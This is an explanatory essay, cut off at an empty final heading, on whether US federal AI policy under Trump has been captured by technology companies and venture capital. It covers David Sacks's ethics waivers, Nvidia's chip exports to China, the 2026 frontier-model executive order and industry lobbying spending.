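# Has US federal AI policy been captured by the tech industry and venture capital?

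## What would it mean for AI policy to be captured, and who has been accused of it?

Since Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, critics have accused technology companies and the venture capital firms behind them of controlling US federal policy on artificial intelligence. They cite investors in government posts, executives with ready access to the president, and the industry's spending on lobbying and elections. Defenders say the policy follows from Trump's own views and the need to stay ahead of China. Some defenders also accuse companies and donors who warn about AI's dangers of having captured policy under President Joe Biden and of still trying to do so.

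Several terms of American government recur in this dispute. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It doesn't need a vote in Congress, and it cannot by itself repeal a state law. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them. A special government employee is a temporary federal official who may keep a private job and should serve at most 130 days in any 12 months. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who became Trump's AI adviser, was one.

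### What counts as capture

The modern theory of regulatory capture begins with George Stigler, a University of Chicago economist, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. An industry would want rules rather than money because existing firms would have to share a subsidy with every newcomer it attracted, whereas a limit on newcomers keeps the gains with the existing firms. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana allowed trucks that competed with the railroads to carry only half the load they allowed other trucks. Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory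 of Economic Regulation"*, but people have come to associate it with his argument.

Most complaints about capture today concern rules that are too weak, which Stigler's account does not cover well. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) therefore defines capture more broadly, as the repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Carpenter and Moss call it corrosive capture when the industry gets rules weakened, left unenforced or removed. One of their examples is preemption in the 1990s and early 2000s, when two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind the lenders they supervised.

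Carpenter and Moss also set out what an accuser has to show:

- an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could refute;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action by the industry that aimed at the shift and was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Influence, access and agreement do not by themselves amount to capture. A meeting with the president shows that a company had an opportunity, and a donation suggests a motive. A policy may match the company's wishes because the president already held that view, or because the company's interest happened to coincide with the public's. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter (2014) criticises several generations of scholars for calling such matches capture without ruling out the alternatives. Scholars have for decades quoted an 1892 letter as proof of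 capture, though it proves only what its writer expected. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone, since it would come round to the railroads' view.

This is a demanding standard, and Carpenter and Moss concede that it will miss some real cases. The hardest part is defining the public interest. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* reports that scholars have failed to find an objective way to identify capture, because the usual definitions contain a value judgement. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter proposes using the statutes that Congress has passed as the measure of the public interest, and asking whether an industry has shifted policy away from them. That measure offers little to go on for AI, since Congress has not passed a general law on frontier models (the most capable models of their time).

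Carpenter and Moss think deregulation is less likely to be capture when voters have endorsed it than when an agency acts on its own. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. That promise helps Trump's defenders on the repeal, but much less on chip exports or state laws, which it did not mention.

Capture also comes in degrees. In weak capture, an industry has reduced a rule's value, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. In strong capture, the public would be better off scrapping the rule or replacing the whole arrangement. So whether AI policy has been captured need not have a yes-or-no answer, and the answer may differ between export controls and state laws.

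### What researchers have found in AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts included current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, and none then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Wei and colleagues showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

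| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: shaping which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture: funding and steering university research | 10 |
| Information management: withholding or selecting facts about AI systems | 9 |
| Status: officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
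| Media capture | 7 |

Most of the experts feared weak regulation or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, the danger that dominated public argument at the time. Most did not believe that US policy was already captured, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. They named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so even a small group of specialists had no single account of the public interest to measure policy against. The interviews took place a year before Trump's second term, and they record what informed people believed about influence without tracing any particular decision to it.

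In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested for "information capture", in which companies swamp regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. They studied the written comments that anyone may send to a federal agency when it proposes a rule or asks for information. They collected 40 dockets of these comments on AI from 10 agencies. After removing very short comments, duplicates and mass mailings, they had 2,664 comments, from which they extracted every source cited.

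For comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate, while businesses relied mostly on websites. Businesses did not stand out for citing their own work either, as 38 organisations of several kinds accounted for more than half of all self-citations. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture.

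The word "alone" is important because many of the dockets have not led to a rule, so the researchers could not measure whether regulators followed anyone's evidence. A company that can get a meeting with a senior official also has little need to cite evidence. The result rules out one suspected route of capture but does not address lobbying, appointments or election money.

### OpenAI and the licensing dispute of 2023

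The first big dispute over capture in AI was about too much regulation. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. Start-up investors and developers of open models, which anyone may download and modify, saw this as a market leader asking the government to keep out competitors. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in an essay that June that people sincerely worried about AI were lending credibility to executives who wanted a government-protected cartel.

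Their evidence was the proposal itself and OpenAI's obvious commercial motive. OpenAI replied that licences should apply only above a high threshold, exempting smaller companies and open-source projects below it. One of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed, an economist at a think tank, thought the worry misplaced because no start-up could afford a billion-dollar training run. Ball (2025) answers this well in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, noting that the frontier moves quickly, so a threshold that covers only the largest firms today will cover much smaller ones in a few years. Ball thinks that a central AI regulator would invite capture, but also that technology firms have rarely lobbied for barriers against their rivals.

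Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, makes the general case against new technology laws on similar grounds. Large companies are organised and have a lot at stake, while the harm from a bad rule is spread thinly across everyone else, so Google and Facebook will probably shape the rules meant to restrain them. This argument gives a reason to expect capture, but it cannot show that capture happened. In the licensing dispute it did not happen, because Congress never created the agency or the licence. Wei and colleagues list Andreessen, his firm and Altman among the corporate figures whose talk of capture seems to serve their own interests.

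### The effective altruism charge

A related accusation concerned donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that directs money to the causes its members judge most valuable, including reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement and funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had financed a programme that paid the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Politico later reported that the RAND Corporation, a research institute that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft Biden's executive order on AI. The order, signed that October, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Critics added that Open Philanthropy and its main donor had financial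 ties to leading AI laboratories.

The fellowship programme and RAND both defended their independence. (Wei was a RAND fellow when the interview study appeared, and a RAND committee approved its protocol, which is worth knowing when the subject is who funds AI policy research.)

A foundation is not a regulated industry, but the charge of capture could still apply to it. Carpenter and Moss allow that activists can also capture regulation if they value something, such as safety, more than the public does and distort policy to match. The critics here could point to an actual change of policy, and journalists had reported that donor-funded people were close to it. But the critics had no convincing argument that reporting safety tests harmed the public. If it did not, the episode was successful advocacy by people with money, which may be objectionable for other reasons. Trump revoked the order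 on his first day back in office.

### Sacks against Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay arguing that fear was an appropriate response to AI. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was using fear to pursue a strategy of regulatory capture, and blamed the company for a rush of state laws that hurt start-ups. Sacks could cite Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and its opposition to a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Anthropic has since funded part of a political network that supports stronger safeguards.

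Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied within days that the company would prefer a single federal standard, that start-ups were among its most important customers, and that SB 53 exempted small companies. The law's main duties do fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They bind Anthropic but not its smaller rivals, so the law is an unlikely way to keep those rivals out. Sacks was right that Anthropic sought to influence legislation, which the company did openly. But this was state legislation, and federal policy at the time was moving against what Anthropic wanted.

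### The charge against the companies around Trump

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, joined a coalition of labour, consumer and environmental organisations that published a "People's AI Action Plan" in July 2025 in response to the White House's AI Action Plan. The coalition said the White House plan was "written by Big Tech interests", an accusation central to the present dispute. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, quotes the coalition's statement with approval.

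Birhane and colleagues have tried to examine the charge systematically. They listed 27 "mechanisms of capture", from lobbying and the revolving door to hyping technology, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles about AI regulation in the United States, Britain and the European Union. The most common justification, which appeared in 16 of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

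Those numbers are weaker than they look. A quarter of the articles came from a collection the researchers had assembled on capture. The two people who read each article chose exactly the same labels for only 21 of the 100 before discussing their differences. More importantly, the study counts lobbying as an instance whether or not it changed anything, and Birhane and colleagues say they do not measure how far capture occurs. Their catalogue of methods is useful, but anyone who alleges capture still has to show that one of those methods influenced a decision.

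The White House says that its plan serves the country by winning a technological race with China, and that officials drew on more than 10,000 public comments in writing it. The number of comments is weak evidence against capture, since officials choose which ones to heed. The argument about China is harder to assess. In early 2024, Wei and colleagues' interviewees were already describing it as a standard industry line. They said companies regularly told policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an "AI arms race". The interviews show that companies promoted the argument before Trump's return, but not whether they persuaded him or he already agreed with them, or whether the argument is correct.

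### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Anthropic faced the accusation again, this time from the opposite side. Politico obtained a confidential bill on frontier AI that the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine the laboratories, which could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. BagheeraAltered's *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (2026) says that a federal judge would have the power to halt a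 model, and that the bill would preempt some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting.

Safety advocates, who had been Anthropic's natural allies, were furious. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and argued that the draft might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. Hashim saw it as a victory for Anthropic's business interests over its professed concern for safety. Anthropic replied that the bill contained sensible proposals it had advocated openly since June. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that the company also promised a revision.

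If Hashim is right about the bill's effect, it would be an attempt at corrosive capture, whereas Sacks had accused Anthropic of seeking rules heavy enough to crush start-ups. A former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues described a motive that would fit both complaints. A large company may want the law to require what it already does, because this costs it nothing and forces competitors to catch up. The draft is direct evidence that Anthropic tried to write the rules for its own industry, and accusers seldom have evidence this explicit. But Congress has not enacted the bill, so it has not yet changed policy.

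## Have investors and chipmakers used their access to the president to change policy?

Sacks, who accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, is the critics' main example of an investor steering AI policy from inside the government. He advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency from January 2025 to March 2026 while remaining a partner at Craft Ventures, the venture capital firm he co-founded. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had no comparable job but met the president repeatedly. Decisions on chip exports to China and on federal review of frontier models show how much such access influenced policy.

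### Sacks's investments and the ethics waivers

*Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (The New York Times, 30 November 2025) reported that Sacks still held 708 technology investments, personally or through Craft, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. According to Gizmodo's *438 Reasons to Doubt That David Sacks Should Work for the Federal*, 438 holdings were in software or hardware firms that promoted themselves as AI companies, as almost every start-up did by then. It is therefore hard to estimate from these totals how much any one policy would earn him.

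The reporters estimated that removing government obstacles, as Sacks had urged, could bring companies such as Nvidia up to $200 billion in new sales (quoted in The Lowdown Blog, 2025). They wrote that some of his advice went against national security recommendations and alarmed White House colleagues. They also cited Anduril, a weapons company in Craft's portfolio. Sacks helped draft the AI Action Plan, which encouraged military use of AI, and two months later Anduril announced a $159 million Pentagon contract for headset prototypes. Anduril replied that its talks with the Army had begun before the plan came out. If so, the contract is unlikely to have resulted from the plan.

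Sacks could work on AI policy because the White House had given him ethics waivers. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to take part in matters that affect their own finances, unless the person who appointed them decides that their financial interest is too small to compromise their work. According to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver for His AI Crypto Czar*, the White House counsel granted the first waiver on 5 March 2025. It covered "particular matters of general applicability" in the digital asset industry, meaning rules for the whole industry rather than, for example, a contract with one company. A second waiver covered AI.

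Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called David Sacks's waivers "sham ethics waivers" in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). She said they lacked any rigorous analysis of whether he would make policy for the public's benefit, and compared them to a pardon issued in advance. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee said nobody outside the government could check the first waiver's factual claims because the White House had not released Sacks's financial disclosure form.

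Senator Elizabeth Warren and seven other members of Congress also questioned whether Sacks had exceeded the 130-day limit on his appointment. They wrote in September 2025, on the administration's 166th business day. According to *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation* (2025), published by Warren's office, an official who had worked every business day since the inauguration would have reached the limit on 25 July. However, the limit counts only days worked, which allows two and a half days a week over a year, and the signatories did not know how many days Sacks had worked.

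Sacks hired defamation lawyers, who called the Times's allegations unfounded. Their letter said that he had taken every step the Office of Government Ethics found necessary and had sold the relevant holdings on time, according to The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict* (2025). *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025) reported that Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, of which at least $85 million belonged to Sacks. He also gave up stakes in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, and said that the job had cost him a lot of money.

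Some defenders accept that there was a conflict of interest. *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?* (Shontell, 2025) argues that a policy adviser who understands the technology will almost inevitably have money in it, and that this is a small drawback compared with the benefit of competence. That's a fair argument for hiring investors, but it does less to justify letting them keep hundreds of investments.

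Trump fired the ethics office's Senate-confirmed director a month before the first waiver, which makes the office's approval less reassuring. Sacks may also have steered policy towards his industry without breaking any ethics rule. It is also possible that he had a conflict of interest that did not change his advice. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and a fierce opponent of Sacks, told NPR that his bigger problem was with Sacks's judgement.

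### The science council and the revolving door

Sacks left the White House job on 26 March 2026, saying his time as a special government employee had ended. Bose reported for Reuters that Sacks would co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, where he could make recommendations on technology well beyond AI. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) lists Huang, Marc Andreessen and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, among the members. The council cannot write or repeal rules, but it gives these executives an official role in advising on policies that affect their companies.

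Sriram Krishnan, previously a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, joined the White House as senior policy adviser on AI and played a central part in the AI Action Plan. In June 2026 he announced that he would leave at the end of the month. He gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026). He planned to found an outside institution to keep working on AI policy.

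Sriram Krishnan's last months in office fit the usual picture of a revolving door less well than the rest of his career. *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in May the former investor helped broker an agreement under which Google, Microsoft and xAI would let the government examine new models before release, with a 30-day review. The agreement provided for more government oversight than the companies were legally obliged to accept.

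### Chip exports to China

Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train and run advanced AI models. Under Biden, the Commerce Department barred it from selling its best ones to China, so Nvidia made a weaker chip, the H20, to fit within the limits. Trump first tightened those limits and then loosened them:

- In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, which halted sales.
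- In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences.
- In August 2025 Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales.
- In December 2025 he said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25%.
- In January 2026 the department published a rule under which it considers H200 applications case by case. Chips must pass testing in the United States, and China may receive at most half the volume that American customers do.

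Huang lobbied for these changes in person, meeting Trump days before the July reversal and again days before the H200 announcement. But he did not always succeed. NPR reported in April 2025 that the White House had shelved the H20 limit after Huang attended a dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club, yet the administration imposed the limit within days. In October, according to The Wall Street Journal, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other senior officials talked Trump out of discussing sales of Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips, with China's president, Xi Jinping.

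Trump also had his own reasons. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the July reversal was part of a deal to obtain rare-earth magnets from China. Trump said he had asked Huang for 20% of the revenue and settled for 15%. The industry got what it wanted, but the president charged for permission to export rather than simply doing as the industry asked.

Huang, Sacks and Lutnick have all defended the sales as a way to keep China dependent on American technology. They argue that if Chinese developers build on Nvidia's chips and software, they will be slower to adopt Huawei's, and Nvidia can spend the revenue on research. China hawks in Congress and former security officials reply that China's AI companies lack computing power more than anything else, and that the sales will also help China's armed forces. In July 2025 a group of 20 security experts, including Trump's former deputy national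 security adviser Matt Pottinger, called the H20 decision a strategic misstep. They noted that the H20 was very good at running finished models, though poor at training them.

I find the hawks' case stronger, because selling chips to China makes it dependent on American technology only if it keeps buying them. In 2025 the Chinese government discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's H20 and kept supporting domestic chipmakers. It can let its companies use American chips while chips are scarce, then have them switch to Huawei's once those are good enough.

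For chips, though not for frontier models, a statute can serve as Carpenter's measure of the public interest. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 directs the government to restrict exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential and harm American security. It also says that national security depends on American leadership in technology, which Nvidia can cite in its favour. The payments are harder to reconcile with the act, which forbids charging a fee for a licence application.

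According to International Business Times' *US Approved 880,000 AI Chips For China. Pentagon-Linked Firms On List* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed applications to send China about 3.4 million AI chips between December 2025 and May 2026. The government had approved 880,000, roughly a quarter. Approval doesn't mean the chips were shipped, but the government did loosen its restrictions, though it didn't grant everything the companies asked for.

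YAC News' *Trump's Nvidia stock trades and China AI chip approvals face congressional investigation* (2026) reports that Trump's accounts traded Nvidia shares while he was approving the company's sales to China, and that Nvidia pledged $25 million to his White House ballroom. The conflict-of-interest law does not apply to presidents. YAC News is a little-known outlet, and neither fact shows that money changed Trump's mind, but both give investigators in Congress a reason to ask whether it did.

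### Nvidia and the defence bill

Congress has been less receptive to Nvidia than Trump has. In late 2025 senators added the GAIN AI Act to their version of the annual defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers offer scarce chips to American buyers before exporting them to China. Nvidia and the White House opposed it, and negotiators dropped it that December. The technology industry had no common position on the measure, as Microsoft, which stood to get the chips, supported it.

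Nvidia tried again in 2026, when it and AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften the chip limits in the next defence bill, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Those limits included the AI OVERWATCH Act, which was added to the bill in July. Warren warned that Nvidia's profits might override national security and pressed Trump to keep Huang out of the negotiations.

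A chip-smuggling scandal involving Huang followed. In mid-November, while Huang was out of his post, the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public comments on it. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described the rule as the first policy response to the scandal. Public Citizen, a consumer group, criticized the department's handling of the scandal in *How Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department Mishandled the Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*. By 30 November, Huang was chief executive again and due to testify to Congress that week. *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026) reported the company's promise of stronger compliance.

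On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill. House and Senate leaders had already agreed. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress has not yet passed the final bill.

That would be a real but limited defeat for Nvidia. The government could still approve H200 sales to China case by case, so Congress would leave in place the main concession that Nvidia won from Trump. Chip policy is the critics' best evidence, because it moved in Nvidia's favour after Huang, its chief executive, had pressed for the change in person, and against the advice of many security experts. It is unclear how much Huang influenced the change, since Trump was also negotiating over trade and was interested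 in the revenue.

### The order on frontier models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company restricted access to it. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested the government might license AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him. Officials then spent weeks negotiating a milder executive order under which developers could volunteer their models for government testing. Its main supporters were Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

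Trump planned to sign the AI executive order on 21 May with technology executives around him. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reports that Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg had each spoken to Trump since the previous evening. Sacks argued that voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American companies and help China. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) adds that Sacks had attended official briefings on the order that week and reportedly said he would not oppose it.

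OpenAI and Anthropic supported the order. Musk and Zuckerberg run competing AI developers, so the industry was divided. According to Semafor, the callers succeeded because they had allies at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Comparing the May draft, published in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, with the final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, shows how little changed:

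| Provision | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before a model goes to other "trusted partners" | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Participation by developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Who decides which models qualify | Director of the National Security Agency | The same |
| Mandatory licensing | Order gives no authority for it | The same |
| Commerce Department's part in consultations | Through the head of its standards institute | Through the commerce secretary, acting through that institute |

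Sacks had objected that review might become mandatory, but the draft already included a clause ruling out licensing. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, quotes Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, who thought Sacks had won the battle over the delay but "lost the war". Some in the industry had wanted the review cut to 14 days, but Trump settled on 30, which matched the agreement that Krishnan had already helped negotiate and to which Musk's company was a party.

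The timing suggests that the calls caused the delay, since Trump presumably already disliked regulation on Wednesday, when the White House was inviting executives to watch him sign the order. But that dislike made him easy to persuade. One of Axios's sources said the order was cancelled because he "just hates regulation", which his record makes believable, and he said himself that it might get in the way of America's lead over China. The accounts of the calls rely heavily on unnamed sources, and another report blamed the cancellation on the number of chief executives who could not attend.

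The callers had less effect on the final policy. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* describes how Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross revived the order, while executives at several of the largest AI firms told officials that they could not delay it forever. Trump signed once he felt that enough of the industry accepted a 30-day review. The three callers' access to Trump therefore got them a 12-day delay and a review period 60 days shorter. Mehta and Williams write in CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that the episode confirms that leading technology executives can delay White House policy or let it proceed. I would draw a narrower conclusion, since they delayed the order by less than two weeks.

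It is also debatable whether the shorter review harmed the public. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) supported the original order but accepted that 90 days was a significant delay in a fast-moving race, and that secret government tests could let officials favour some companies over others. They objected more strongly to the process, in which a few private calls overrode officials from several agencies who had negotiated a text for weeks. Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked him to require testing, and 79% of Republican voters favoured it in a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safeguards, so Trump's defenders cannot easily claim that his voters wanted less oversight.

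### From voluntary review to the September accord

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from public use by applying export controls to them, which few captured governments would do. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval of a wider release. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that review had become voluntary "in name only".

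This is strong evidence that AI developers do not control federal policy. It is weaker evidence against favouritism, because the administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. But OpenAI, which had no such dispute with the White House, also had to wait.

In August the administration completed the detailed framework for reviewing models but kept it private. Smaller developers complained in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that they did not know whether the government would accept open models. If it didn't, customers might prefer "government-approved" products from larger rivals. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could enable regulatory capture. This would be capture in Stigler's sense, in which rules protect established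 firms. Critics usually accuse Trump of the reverse. It is hard to tell whether the concern is justified while the framework remains secret.

On 29 September Trump brought the leading companies to the White House again. He signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), which changed little beyond official vocabulary. He also signed a more important document, an accord with Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

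*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up "robust internal controls", have an independent auditor assess them, and create board committees to review the results. All of this is voluntary, and the companies were already doing some of it or had promised to. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would consult the industry before naming someone to oversee it. The same day, he promised never to stifle the technology's growth.

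The accord gave the companies a policy they could readily accept. Amodei also signed it, although he said that how to address AI's "very real risks" was still under discussion. But the accord did not replace any stricter federal rule, and the government can still restrict models as it did in June. The critics' stronger objection is that the companies will help choose who oversees them.

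## What has the industry's lobbying and election money achieved?

Musk and Zuckerberg helped change the president's mind by telephone in May 2026, but few executives can do that. Companies also pay lobbyists to press their case in Congress and the federal agencies, and some companies, along with their executives and investors, pay for election advertising. Spending on both has grown quickly since 2023, but its effects are harder to establish than the amounts.

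### Lobbying totals and what they omit

Companies that lobby the federal government must report their spending every quarter. Meta spends far more on lobbying than the AI laboratories do, but the laboratories' spending has grown faster.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $19.3m | $24.2m | $26.3m | $19.0m (to September) |
| Nvidia | – | $0.64m | $4.9m | $2.6m (to June) |
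| OpenAI | $0.26m | $1.7m | nearly $3m | $2.2m (to June) |
| Anthropic | $0.28m | $0.72m | $3.1m | over $3.5m (to June) |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $0.95m | $1.7m | $2.7m (to September) | $0.66m (to March) |

Most of the figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025), and most of those for 2025 come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Much of the last column comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Anthropic's first two figures are less reliable because they come from PowerMap (2026), a website that lists Meta's 2025 total under 2024.

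The latest lobbying filings cover July to September 2026. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million combined, 23% more than in the previous quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the previous quarter, but Issue One's figures for the three companies total only $4.4 million. POGO evidently counts more than Issue One does, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

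These totals cover every subject on which a company lobbies, and the filings do not divide the money by subject. Meta's lobbyists, for example, also work on child safety, privacy and energy. The number of lobbyists working on AI better indicates how much attention it receives. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that 3,570 lobbyists worked on AI at least once in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2020.

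The totals also omit election spending, donations to the president's projects and most of the value of personal access. A chief executive who spends less than a fifth of working time on lobbying does not have to register as a lobbyist. Nvidia spent less than a fifth as much as Meta on lobbying in 2025, yet it won the chip concessions that Huang had pressed for in person. Anthropic outspent OpenAI in the first half of 2026, but the Commerce Department still forced Anthropic to withdraw its models in June.

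Issue One argues in *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack Up Victories* that the industry's spending "paid off". It also says that the White House intervened to spare Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety in July 2026. If so, the two executives received a real favour, but listing favours alongside payments does not show that the payments bought them. The lobbyists also have conflicting aims, since Anthropic has pressed for tighter chip controls and Nvidia for looser ones.

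### Andreessen Horowitz and "Little Tech"

Andreessen Horowitz has a broader political programme than any of the AI laboratories. Its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, published *The Little Tech Agenda* in July 2024. They said start-ups, which they call "Little Tech", had no voice in Washington while large companies used regulation to protect themselves. They called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups, attacked a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, and promised to back politicians of either party who supported start-ups.

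Part of this argument is sound. A rule that costs every developer $1 million a year hardly affects Google but could ruin a company with ten employees. But Andreessen Horowitz profits when the companies it invests in rise in value, whatever their size, and one of them is OpenAI, which is now a large company. Andreessen also joined Meta's board in 2008. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 apply mainly to large developers, so opposition to such laws protects OpenAI and Meta more directly than it protects a new company.

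The firm also spends far more on politics than its peers. By mid-2025 it had spent $1.49 million on federal lobbying that year, slightly more than the venture capital industry's trade association, while Sequoia Capital had spent $120,000, according to The American Bazaar. Americans for Financial Reform, which campaigns for tighter financial rules, counts more than $115 million in election spending by the firm and its founders in the 2026 cycle. Much of that spending concerns cryptocurrency. Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor* reports that $47.5 million went to Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC.

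Andreessen also had access to Trump. According to a profile by the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence, he said in December 2024 that he was spending about half his time at Mar-a-Lago, helping Trump with appointments and policy. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at his firm, then helped write the AI Action Plan, which encouraged developers to release open models, as the firm had long urged. The firm's influence on that point is plausible, but other companies and many academics wanted it too.

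### OpenAI's requests and the AI Action Plan

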